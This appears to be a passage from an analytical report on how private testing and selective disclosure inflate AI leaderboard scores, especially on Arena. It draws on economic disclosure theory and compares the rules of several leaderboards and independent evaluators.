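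In the main experiment, Alibaba's small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests or solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a fixed selection set and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items that the loop never used. They registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated each setting eight times.

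With 16 items in the selection set, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the setting. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Best-of-N selection alone could account for errors this large. If 80 versions were equally good, with an accuracy of 70% and unrelated errors, the highest score would be about 24 points too high on 16 items and 7 points too high on 256. The real versions were related, and most were worse than the one they would have replaced, which reduces the bias. There is no sign in these figures of the much faster growth that a deliberate attack can produce.

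The loops may even limit the damage themselves. If a version wins partly by luck, its score is hard for later versions to beat unless they benefit from the same luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It works somewhat like the Ladder's margin and could also block real improvements, though their data doesn't show how often that happens.

Established tools also reported inflated gains. GEPA, a program that improves a model's instructions by analyzing the model's mistakes, reported a gain of 38.8 points on the question-sorting task when it selected instructions using 16 items, but the gain on held-out items was 19.2. For the bank requests, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. For the mathematics problems, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the held-out score fell by 0.9. With 256 items, the reported and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

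A larger selection set made GEPA's reported scores more accurate but did not improve its results. In longer runs on question sorting, GEPA gained 18.5 points with 16 items in the set and 19.0 with 256. A developer can therefore make real progress while using a score that greatly exaggerates it.

Stricter rules for accepting changes didn't improve the results either. Hu and Tang tried a significance test, a rule that used estimates from earlier runs, and a rule that chose a version on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher. The significance test avoided some false improvements but also rejected real ones, and it lowered held-out accuracy on question sorting by 7 to 12 points. Requiring a margin of improvement makes a public leaderboard more trustworthy, but it can slow down a developer who uses it.

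Testing the starting and final versions on 64 items that the loop had never used gave a more accurate figure to report. It removed the average bias and took about a tenth as many evaluations as the search. A single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points, compared with 15.5 for the loop's own figure, so 64 items are too few to confirm a small gain.

### Automated search against a leaderboard

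These findings apply most directly to fixed tests. For example, a developer who runs an automated search against the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified should expect the final score to be too high, even if every change looked like a sensible improvement. If the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 1 to 5 points that Hu and Tang found with 256 items would become roughly 1 to 4 points with 500. This estimate is rough because they tested changes to instructions on short tasks and did not study agents or programming.

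Hiding the questions doesn't prevent adaptive reuse. Changing one answer at a time requires knowing which question is which, but using random routers doesn't. Allouah and Duchi fixed each routing rule before looking at the questions, and a real system could apply such a rule to the text of any incoming request. A developer does need many scores, however. The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, which took little computation only because the researchers could reuse archived answers. If a board ran each submission itself, its operators would notice the computation required and could limit submissions.

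The worst case doesn't apply to Arena, because each variant gets new requests and new votes. A developer may learn from one round that voters liked a variant, but the random error in that round's score doesn't affect the error in the next. As long as the errors are independent, testing 27 variants one after another can inflate the published score by no more than testing them all at once would, about 22 points with 1,000 votes each. Attacks on the scale of Allouah and Duchi's would also be impractical on Arena. At 1,000 votes per score, 32,768 submissions would take about 33 million votes, more than six times the total Arena reported in May 2026.

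Private iteration on Arena can still raise scores by a lot, mostly because the developer learns what voters like. Those gains hold up with new votes, whether or not the model becomes more useful. The developer can also compare versions more easily on a substitute, such as the fixed ArenaHard test or an AI judge trained on past votes. Repeatedly picking the version that scores best can then raise the substitute's score through luck and the substitute's quirks, and the part due to luck would disappear in a later Arena test with new votes.

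Adaptive search is harder for outsiders to correct for than best-of-N selection. The method in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* assumes a fixed family of variants, and its guarantee doesn't cover variants that the developer created in response to benchmark scores. An outsider who knew only how many variants the developer tried could not correct for these, because the possible error also depends on which scores the developer saw and how it used them.

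## Why unpublished results do not give themselves away

Readers of a leaderboard can't see a developer's unpublished scores, but they could treat missing results as a bad sign. If every reader did so, a developer would gain nothing by hiding a poor score. Economists worked out this argument in the early 1980s. Under the right conditions, such suspicion leads to full disclosure even when no rule requires it. Leaderboards with private testing don't meet those conditions, mainly because readers don't know which tests took place.

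### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may be vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and enforce a guarantee. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

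The same would happen among developers if everyone knew that each had one private score. Readers might first assume that a silent developer had an average score. Developers with above-average scores would then publish, which would lower the average among those still silent, and the best of those would publish in turn. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

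Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to them. Milgrom notes that this proof takes an extreme view of what buyers can check, since they can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests that a more realistic model might make the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he doesn't develop one.

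### Conditions that leaderboards don't meet

The argument requires statements that readers can check. Published Arena scores largely meet this condition because Arena computes them itself. But readers can't check a developer's claim to have tested only one variant, because they have no access to Arena's records.

Readers can assume that a hidden score is bad only if the developer also has nothing to lose by publishing a good one. Publishing a number takes little effort, but competitors can learn about a coming product or a line of research from the score of an unreleased variant. A developer might therefore keep even a good score private.

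A leaderboard also normally shows only one score for each released model. A second version of Milgrom's model has a similar limit, where buyers can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. When k is one, this is best-of-N. The buyers still aren't fooled, because they know N and can allow for the selection.

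The most serious failure is that leaderboard readers don't know N. When investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Dye analysed this case in 1985, and Jung and Kwon developed the analysis in 1988.

Grossman's apples show how much this matters. Suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, but only a fraction p of sellers have counted their apples. Those who haven't counted must stay silent, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. If buyers value a silent seller's box at x apples, sellers who have counted fewer than x will stay silent too. Buyers are right on average only if x equals the average number of apples in all the silent sellers' boxes, which gives

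$$x = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

If half of the sellers have counted, x is about 41, so a seller with 30 apples says nothing and gets the price of 41 apples. If 90% have counted, x falls to 24, and at 99% it is still 9. Full unravelling happens only when buyers are certain that every seller has counted.

*Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) lets the sender design the test as well. The test produces evidence only sometimes, and a sender who gets evidence can pretend there was none. When the test is unlikely to produce evidence, the sender chooses one that shows only whether quality is above or below a threshold.

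Selective disclosure on Arena leaves no visible gap. When a seller omits a label, buyers can notice that it is missing, but a developer that has tested 27 variants and released one has a published score like everyone else's. Readers would have to be suspicious of a score that is accurate but doesn't reflect the other variants.

Readers also have to draw the right conclusions, and experiments give mixed evidence on whether they do. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose which verifiable evidence to show from a larger pool, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, another experiment, researchers who could manipulate a sample behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators who judged their results departed from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being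 able to manipulate. Many leaderboard readers may not know that private testing exists, so they are unlikely to correct for it better than evaluators in an experiment designed around selection.

### One pass from five tries

A simple example shows how much the number of tries matters even to a careful reader. Suppose that good models pass a test 80% of the time and ordinary models pass 30% of the time. Before seeing any result, the reader thinks a developer's models are equally likely to be good or ordinary. After one test and one pass, the chance that they are good is

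$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.3} = 73\%$$

Now suppose the developer tests five variants of the same quality and publishes a pass if any of them passes. A developer with good models almost always gets a pass, since all five variants fail only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But a developer with ordinary models also gets one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A reader who knows about the five tests should put the chance of a good model at only 55%.

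| Tries | Good models get a pass | Ordinary models get a pass | Chance of a good model after a published pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 2 | 96% | 51% | 65% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 83% | 55% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

A developer that tested only once publishes the same pass as one that tested five times. If readers assume five tries, they will put the one-time tester's chance of having a good model at 55% instead of 73%. If they think half of developers test once and half test five times, they should put the chance at 61% for any developer with a pass. That estimate is 11 percentage points too low for the developer that tested once and 7 too high for the one that tested five times.

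The developer that tested once can't easily avoid this discount. It can show that it passed, but it has no document to prove that it didn't also fail four times. The platform ran the tests, so it could confirm how many there were.

If readers saw all five test results, four passes would raise the chance that the model is good to 94%, and only one pass would lower it to 2%. Publishing only "at least one pass" makes these two records look the same.

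### Models of hidden testing

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studies a sender whose research effort readers can't observe. Readers can work out how much research would be worthwhile for the sender, and they treat any shortfall in the results as bad news. As a result, the sender does more research than it would if readers could observe its effort, discloses all of it and is worse off.

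In the example above, suppose the developer could publish every result and readers expected five. If it tested once and published that pass, readers would assume the other four tests had failed and put the chance of a good model at 2%. To avoid that suspicion, the developer would have to run four more tests and publish all five results. Such extra research can benefit society, so Henry finds that compulsory disclosure can reduce welfare by removing the reason to do the research.

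In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) point out that Henry's result depends on the sender fixing the amount of research in advance, which lets readers deduce the amount. In their model, the sender decides after each result whether to run another test. Readers can work out the sender's plan but not how many tests were run, because that depends on luck. The sender can hide failures and can't prove that a test never happened.

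In one of their examples, each test is right seven times out of eight, and the two possible answers start out equally likely. The sender wants a favourable decision whatever the truth. If one favourable result is enough to get it, the sender's behaviour depends on how much the decision is worth compared with the cost of a test.

| Value of the decision | What the sender does | Chance that the claim is true after one favourable result |
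|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.6 times the cost of a test | gives up after one failure | 87.5% |
| 4.6 to 7.1 times | gives up after two failures | 81% |
| 8 times or more | continues until a test succeeds | 50% |

A favourable result is informative here only because some senders give up. Each failure makes the sender less hopeful about the next test, until another try isn't worth its cost. When the decision is valuable enough, no sender gives up, and every sender eventually has a favourable result to show. Readers then learn nothing from such a result, so they would refuse to accept a single result.

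Readers can respond by demanding more evidence. In the middle row, requiring two favourable results instead of one raises the chance that the claim is true from 81% to 95%, because more senders with false claims give up. But if the sender can show only a limited number of results, persuasion becomes impossible once the stakes are high enough. If tests are free, no number of favourable results is persuasive.

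Readers should therefore trust the same evidence less when it comes from someone who has more to gain or can run tests more cheaply. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's example, a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a large firm with identical evidence. On a leaderboard, the large firm corresponds to a developer that can produce minor variants cheaply and expects a high rank to attract customers or investment.

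The analogy has a limit, because Arena gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. A developer who keeps retrying a pass-or-fail test can eventually pass by luck, but testing more variants on Arena raises the highest score only slowly. As calculated earlier, luck adds about 22 points to the highest score among 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, and it would add only about 36 with 1,000 variants. Readers can safely conclude that a 100-point lead isn't mostly luck, however many variants the developer tried, but a 10-point lead could be.

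Hidden testing can also hurt the party that does it. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender commits publicly to one experiment and can then run others in private. Only the sender knows how many it can run. If the reader is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender could gain by selecting among the results, the sender does worse than it would if it could promise to run no others. A developer in this position would benefit from a way to prove that it had stopped testing.

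### When secrecy helps both sides

In these models, the strongest case for private testing is that people may test more when a disappointing result won't immediately be used against them. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) studies a company that can run free tests on a product until a deadline, when a regulator decides whether to keep it on the market. Both would withdraw a product they knew to be unsafe, but the regulator is more cautious than the company when the evidence is unclear.

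If the tests are public, the company may stop early to avoid producing weak evidence that would worry only the regulator. It may then miss a danger that both would want to act on. If the tests are private, the company can continue until the deadline and report a danger only if the evidence is conclusive. The regulator then removes some unsafe products that it would otherwise have left on the market.

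Both sides gain from secrecy only if their standards are far apart and the regulator already leans towards keeping the product. If their standards are close, the company would test until the deadline even without secrecy, so secrecy only lets it hide results that the regulator would have acted on. When both sides can gain, the regulator does best if its chance of seeing the full record is just low enough for the company to keep testing.

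This supports letting developers test unfinished models in private, since a developer may learn that a variant is bad enough to abandon. The argument is weaker if the developer wants a high rank whatever the model's quality. Herresthal notes that neither side gains from hidden testing when a company wants approval regardless of the truth. The benefit also comes from better decisions about what to release, which a developer could make without using its private score as the public one.

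### When the best of several results is more informative

Selection doesn't always make a result less informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares one random observation with the highest of k observations, for a reader who knows k. The highest observation is more informative if the errors follow a normal or logistic distribution, and less informative if they follow an exponential one.

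Selection both raises the result and changes how much it varies. Very large normal errors are so rare that the highest of k errors usually falls within a narrow range when k is large, and a reader who knows k can subtract the average excess. Large exponential errors are more common, so the highest of them varies more. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, a larger k makes a single reported result more informative when −log F is log-concave, meaning that log(−log F) curves downwards.

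Arena's errors are approximately normal, so the favourable case applies when the variants are equally good. With 1,000 votes each, the highest of 27 scores exceeds the variants' true score by 22 points on average. It typically varies from that average by only about 5.5 points, half the typical error of a single score. A reader who knew there were 27 variants could therefore subtract 22 points and get an estimate as precise as a single test with 4,000 votes. This would still be an inefficient use of the 27,000 votes, since averaging all the scores would reduce the typical error to about 2 points.

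The advantage disappears if the reader doesn't know the number of tries. Suppose half of the developers test once and half test 27 variants. The best fixed correction is to subtract 11 points from every score, which leaves a typical error of about 14 points, compared with 11 points for an ordinary single test.

How informative a published score is also depends on how the developer selected it. Di Tillio and colleagues also examine truncation, in which the reader sees only observations above a cutoff. With normal errors, truncation makes the evidence less informative, whereas taking the highest of k observations makes it more informative. A developer that builds 27 variants and publishes the best score is taking the highest of 27. One that keeps testing equally good variants until a score beats a fixed target, such as a rival's current score, is publishing a truncated result.

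### Why developers test more when rivals do

Developers might prefer that everyone tested only once, but none of them has much reason to be the first to stop at one test. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model leaderboard competition as a game in which each developer's payoff is its win rate against rivals, minus the cost of investing in abilities such as coding and mathematics. A similar calculation applies to private tests, because their value also depends on what rivals do.

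Take two developers whose variants are all equally good, with independent errors of the same size. If one tests n variants and the other tests m, each of the n + m scores is equally likely to be the highest. The first developer therefore takes first place with probability

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

If first place is worth the cost of 100 tests, the number of tests that maximises a developer's expected profit depends on how many its rival runs.

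| Rival's tests | Most profitable number of tests | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 9 | 21 | 70% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 49 | 21 | 30% |

If both developers start with one test, each has a reason to run more, and whenever one adds a test, the other has a reason to follow, until both reach 25. Each still has a 50% chance of finishing first, but has paid for 24 more tests. If one developer went beyond 25, this would discourage the other from testing, because the chance of winning would no longer justify the cost. A third developer of the same quality that tested only once would finish first about 2% of the time (1/51), instead of 33% if all three tested once.

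In practice, some of the tests would find better variants, so the testing wouldn't be entirely wasted. But if either developer alone cut back on testing, it would lose its place on the leaderboard, and readers couldn't tell that it had tested less.

The temptation to report selectively may be growing. Raman and colleagues used data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and found that the top has become increasingly crowded. When scores are closer together, a few points gained by luck move a model past more rivals.

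### What Arena sells to the developers it ranks

Arena could publish how many variants each developer had tried, which would solve the problem facing a developer that tested only once. Whether it wants to depends partly on its customers. In *LMArena*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, Zhang writes that Arena's primary customers are AI model providers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They use private tests to choose among what Zhang calls "dozens of internal options", and often cite high rankings in their press releases.

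The profile, whose figures date mostly from 2025, lists several other sources of income. Arena had begun to offer private arenas, separate copies of the platform where a customer can test models on its own data without publishing the results. It also planned to sell diagnostic reports and tools that connect its evaluations to a developer's training process. It had committed to releasing up to 20% of its preference data and was keeping the rest as a commercial asset, which limits what outsiders can check.

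Investors valued Arena at $600 million in May 2025. Zhang argues that its easiest route to lasting profit is to sell services to the labs whose models it ranks. The most immediate risk of this conflict of interest is that Arena will be slow to adopt rules its largest customers dislike. Publishing the number of private tests would help readers, as well as developers that run few tests, but it would make the best-of-27 score less useful in a press release.

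Arena also has a commercial reason to be strict. Developers value a high rank because the public believes it, so if readers discounted every score for hidden tries, the rank would be worth less to the companies that pay for testing. That damage would build up slowly across the whole platform, while a large customer that objected to a new rule could leave at once.

Private arenas might ease the conflict. If developers chose their variants there and Arena scored the released model only on new public votes, Arena could earn money from private testing without letting lucky test results inflate the public score. Developers that could afford the service would still have a better chance of finding their best variant.

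## Rules on disclosure, limits and re-testing

In their audit, Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant it tests, without letting developers retract any, and limit how many variants each developer can test in private. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 public models in the audit, although its code listed only 47 as retired. They proposed that Arena announce every retirement and retire the weakest 30% of models in each of three groups, proprietary, open-weight and open-source.

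*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended choosing which models to compare by a rule that Arena's founders had proposed in 2024, but found no sign that Arena was using it. The rule favours the pairs of models whose win rate would gain the most precision from one more vote. Other things being equal, a pair with 100 votes would come up about 1,000 times as often as a pair with 10,000. Under this rule, leading developers' models would get extra votes only while their scores were uncertain.

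In its reply, Arena agreed to mark retired models, but its plans did not include a ban on retraction or a limit on variants. Other possible rules are to count only fresh votes, require the released model to match the tested one, and make developers register candidates before seeing any scores.

### Publishing every score

If Arena published every private score, and not just the number of variants tested, readers could better judge how much luck had raised the published score. In an earlier example, a developer tested five variants, which scored 1288, 1295, 1301, 1304 and 1316, and published only the highest score. The five scores average 1301, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If each variant had received 1,000 votes, luck alone would produce that much spread among identical models, so 1301 would be a better guide to the released model than 1316. If each had received 10,000 votes,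 luck would typically account for only 3 or 4 points of spread, and 1316 would be close to the released model's true score.

The highest score would still be too high. A developer could comply with the rule and still announce only the highest of five scores, leaving the other four lower in the table. Arena would therefore also need a rule about which score decides the official rank.

A disclosure rule would also have to cover variants that developers withdraw during testing. A developer that hosts its own model can read the requests and answers as they come in, and so judge how the test is going without seeing any votes. Singh and colleagues want the duty to publish to begin when a variant is submitted, so that developers could not avoid disclosure by withdrawing it.

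Under this rule, honest developers would mainly lose secrecy. A score can reveal a coming product, and the press may treat an abandoned experiment as a failure. Singh and colleagues accept that models need anonymity before a release. As a compromise, Arena could publish each score with the developer's name after a fixed delay. If Arena waited for a release instead, it would never publish the scores of abandoned variants, which are the ones readers lack now. Even with a delay, compulsory publication might discourage some useful tests, as it does in the economic models of Henry and Herresthal.

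Arena says it publishes results only for models the public can use. This makes sense for a table that people consult when choosing a chatbot, but Arena could keep the other scores in a separate archive. Its policy of May 27, 2025 allowed it to release data on models that had never appeared on the board, with each one labelled "anonymous". Outsiders could have calculated scores from such data, but they could not have counted each developer's variants.

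### Publishing the number of variants

Publishing only the number of variants would reveal much less about a company's plans than fuller disclosure would, and Arena already has the records. A reader who knew that 27 variants had each received 1,000 votes could allow for luck having added up to about 22 points to the published score. A developer that had tested only once could also show that it had done so, which it cannot do now.

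Singh and colleagues want developers to disclose the total number of variants they tested before a launch, "including historical submissions". Otherwise, a developer could test 24 variants, pause, test three more and report only three. But a lifetime total would be unfair to a developer that had tested three variants for each of nine models. Its total would also be 27, though each of its published scores would be only the best of three. Arena could publish both the number tested for the released model and the developer's lifetime total.

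Arena would also have to define what counts as a variant. A developer can change how a model behaves by rewriting its system prompt, the instructions it receives before every conversation. If only models with new weights counted as variants, a developer could test 27 system prompts on one model and report a single variant. A safer definition would count every version that receives its own score.

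Even if readers know how many variants were tested, they can't tell exactly how much to subtract from a score, because on fixed tests related variants offer fewer chances of a lucky result than independent ones. In the scenarios in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, 27 related variants require the same deduction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

### Limiting the number of variants

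The audit contains two versions of the proposed limit. In their summary, Singh and colleagues suggest a maximum of three variants "tested concurrently per provider". In the detailed recommendations, they ask for a limit on the number tested for any one launch.

A developer could get around the limit on concurrent tests by testing three variants, collecting the scores and then submitting three more. After nine rounds it would have tried 27 variants, and it could learn from each round. A limit per launch would prevent this, but a developer could then announce small updates more often and get a new allowance each time.

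Limiting developers to three variants instead of 27 would reduce the luck in the top score from 22 points to 9, if the variants are equally good and get 1,000 votes each. It would also prevent some real improvement. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, picking the best of 27 after 1,000 votes each improves the released model by about 24 points on average, compared with about 10 for the best of three. A developer could recover part of the difference by using its own tests to narrow 27 variants to three. This wouldn't add luck to the Arena score, because those tests don't use Arena's votes.

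Singh and colleagues want the limit on private tests to apply to each developer, not each model. Under a per-model limit, a developer could present ten variants of one model as ten different products, because nobody outside a company can check the type or size of a model that runs on the company's own servers. Under a per-developer limit, however, a company preparing a chatbot, a coding model and a small model for phones would get no more tests than a start-up with one product. A large company might also get around the limit by having partners submit variants on its behalf.

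Large developers might still welcome a limit, since it would end the costly race in which each tests more because its rivals do.

### Fresh votes and the history of Arena's policy

Counting only votes cast after a developer has chosen a variant would remove the effect of luck on that choice, but not any real advantage from having more variants to choose from. The developer could also release several versions publicly and advertise the one that did best, though everyone could see the others. The main drawback is delay, since each model needs a second set of votes and a launch without an official score attracts less attention.

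Arena has moved towards this rule in stages. The surviving copy of its 2024 policy, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, mixes text from different years. It gives a total of 800,000 votes, far below the three million in the May 2025 policy, but also announces changes for June and July 2025. It also allows developers to test several variants. Arena first promised to add that permission in its reply to the audit, so its presence in the copy does not show what developers could read in 2024.

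The May 2025 policy fulfilled the promise. The table compares it with earlier practice, as Arena and the audit describe it, and with Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 and the version in force in October 2026. The two 2026 versions agree on the points in the table.

| | Before May 2025 | May 2025 | April and October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes before Arena lists a score | 2,000, including votes from private testing | 3,000, or fewer if the score is precise enough | at least 1,000, "typically more" |
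| Label for privately tested models | none | "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes, if more than 10 models were in testing at once | "preliminary" until "enough" fresh votes |
| Several variants per developer | allowed in practice | allowed | allowed |
| Numerical limit on variants | none | none | none |
| Developer can withdraw an unreleased variant | yes | yes | yes |
| Arena publishes the scores of variants that stay unreleased | no | no | no |
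| Developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models match | no | no | for early releases on Arena |

The threshold in the May 2025 policy was generous. In the audit's count for the first three months of that year, only Meta had more than ten variants on the main board, and Google had exactly ten. A developer that tested ten equally good variants with 3,000 votes each could gain about 10 points by luck and still avoid the label. The wording was also unclear about whether all the models had to come from one developer. By April 2026, Arena had removed the threshold, so every privately tested model now gets the label.

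The new label covers more models but gives readers less information about each one. A model gets the same "preliminary" label whether its developer tested one variant or 27, and the label doesn't lower its score. Readers also can't tell when Arena should remove the label, because the new policy requires only "enough" votes. The 2025 policy set a threshold of 2,000 votes since a model's release, which anyone with dated vote counts could check.

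Arena also removed other numbers from its policy over the same period. In May 2025, it said that it would share up to 20% of the votes from a private test with the developer. It also published the weights that decided how often each model appeared: 5 for a new model until it had 3,000 votes, 3 for a model in the top ten, and 1 otherwise. The current policy mentions only "conversation data" and "adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Arena may need some flexibility, since closely matched models take more votes to rank than models that are far apart. But without the numbers, outsiders can't check whether it treats developers alike.

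### Matching the tested and released models

The 2026 policies also began allowing a developer to make a model available in Arena's own chat and get a public score for it up to two weeks before releasing it elsewhere. The developer must commit publicly to the release, keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days, and confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. If Arena finds a difference or the developer misses the deadline, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it has been re-evaluated.

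Requiring developers to confirm that they will release the exact model listed would have ruled out an early listing for the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, unless Meta had intended to release that model. It would not prevent best-of-N selection, because a developer could still test 27 variants, choose the one with the luckiest score and truthfully confirm that it will release that variant. The early score also relies on votes from before the release, so the public sees it when luck affects it most. If Arena later removes the model, the developer will already have had the publicity.

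The written confirmation applies only to early releases on Arena. A developer that tests a model privately and then launches it through its own service doesn't have to sign anything, although if the public model differs from the tested one, new votes will gradually dilute the old score. Arena also doesn't explain how it would detect such a difference. It can run a model with published weights and compare the answers, but if the model stays on the developer's servers, Arena sees only answers that vary from one run to the next.

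The system prompt is a possible loophole. In May 2025 the rules let a developer recommend one for the test of a public model, and in April 2026 they let it choose one. A prompt that asks for warm, lively answers could win votes for a model that customers would find much plainer without it, even if the weights were identical. The October 2026 rules no longer mention system prompts, but they don't forbid them.

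Arena has also narrowed what can be entered. In 2025 it accepted services a company had built on another developer's model, if the company named the underlying models and kept the service unchanged while it was listed. The current policy admits only "first-party foundation models", which should make it harder to enter a slightly altered copy through a partner.

Under the matching rule, honest developers have to give up late repairs. If a team fixes a safety fault between the test and the launch, the repaired model is no longer the one that Arena tested. An exception for small repairs would be hard to enforce, because a small change in tone can affect how people vote.

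### Registering candidates in advance

None of Arena's policies calls for developers to list their candidates before they see any scores. Such a list would make published results much easier to interpret, because it would supply the fixed family of variants that the method in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* requires. The paper could not establish such a family for any of the leaderboard claims it examined.

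To register, a developer could give Arena a list of its variants, the number of votes planned for each and the rule for choosing a winner. The developer could keep the models secret by submitting a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the model's weights file. Changing the file would change the code, but nobody could learn anything useful about the model from the code. After the launch, an auditor with access to the weights could check that the released model was on the list.

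Registration would show how many variants the developer had tried and whether it had built any of them in response to earlier scores. It would also expose a developer that withdrew a variant halfway through or kept collecting votes until one reached a target. It would not remove the luck from the winner's score. A developer could comply by registering 100 variants or a new list after every round, but the record would show this. The burden on developers is fairly small. A team would have to plan its tests and, if it found a bug partway through, register the corrected model as a new entry.

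ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs tests based on unfamiliar visual puzzles, already demands a stronger commitment. Entrants in its 2026 competition must make their solutions open source before they receive official private scores, so they can't withdraw a disappointing method or improve it after seeing the result. A company that sells access to its model is unlikely to accept those terms, but it could deposit a fingerprint of its model.

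### Rules on other boards

Kaggle contests have separate public and private scores, and teams usually choose their final entries before they see any private scores. If a team had two final entries and the better one counted, luck could still add about half a standard error to its result, however many entries it had tried earlier.

In its 2025 Kaggle contest, ARC Prize used one hidden set of tasks for the live leaderboard and another for the prize results, which it scored once, after the contest closed. The live set contained 120 tasks, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If a system solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a team with many tries could easily rise several points by luck. Those lucky gains don't carry over to the final score, because it is based on separate tasks.

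ARC Prize has a different policy for the commercial models on its main leaderboard. It tells developers not to treat its evaluations as an "iterative development tool". It scores each configuration in a single run, so nobody can pick the better of two results. It often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which control how much work the model does before it answers, and it explains any result that it leaves out. Its funders include AI companies, but it doesn't let them delay or edit results. If a developer breaks the rules, ARC Prize can publicly invalidate the developer's scores and bar it permanently.

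The policy still leaves a gap for unreleased models. ARC Prize promises to publish a result within 30 days of the model's public release, so it has no deadline if the developer never releases the model. It also sets no limit on how many unreleased variants it will test. A developer that learned its results early could choose among them, although ARC Prize decides what to test and doesn't offer repeated rounds. The policy also puts small developers at a disadvantage, because a commercial service normally needs revenue of more than $10 million a month to qualify for the main board. ARC Prize treats that revenue as a sign that customers will punish a model that is good only at benchmarks.

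ARC Prize compares each open-source entry's scores on public and hidden tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 hidden tasks, it accepts a new score only if the two scores differ by no more than three points. This limits how much luck can raise a winning score. But three points is less than the standard error of a 50% score on the hidden tasks, so an honest entry could fail the check by chance unless the two sets match very closely in difficulty.

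The data company Scale AI has the strictest limit. Its leaderboard division, Scale Labs, features a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. In its launch announcement, Scale (2024) explains that developers may see test questions in the logs of their own services. Because the rule applies to the developer and not to each model, it also prevents a developer from submitting successive variants to the same test. The developer can still use its own tests to decide which model to submit first, but it can't pick a model for a lucky score on Scale's test.

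Under this rule, a developer's next model has to wait for new questions, even if it is much better. Scale said in 2024 it aimed to refresh the boards several times a year. It also allowed an exception for major launches, whose results it would show in grey with a warning. The current boards suggest the rule is not absolute, since Anthropic's Fable 5.1 appears as a new entry alongside the older Fable 5 on a test of restructuring code. Scale may have used the exception or changed the tasks, or the rule may not apply to that test.

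Leaderboard operators can also select results. On one game-playing benchmark, Epoch AI, a research organisation, used to run models at two settings for handling long conversations and keep the better result. It now uses one setting for all models except Claude Fable models, which use a different one, but the older results remain on the board. If the two settings worked equally well and their errors were independent, the older scores would be about half a standard error too high on average. Epoch AI explains these practices, so readers can allow for them.

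### Who holds the right to publish

Developers have only indirect control over which scores Arena publishes. They have more direct control over the work of outside AI safety evaluators when they can block or edit the evaluators' reports. These reports are not rankings, but leaderboards could take some ideas from the terms on which the evaluators work.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses these terms. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a veto limits what readers can infer from a series of favourable reviews, because an unfavourable one might never be published.

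The terms changed in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

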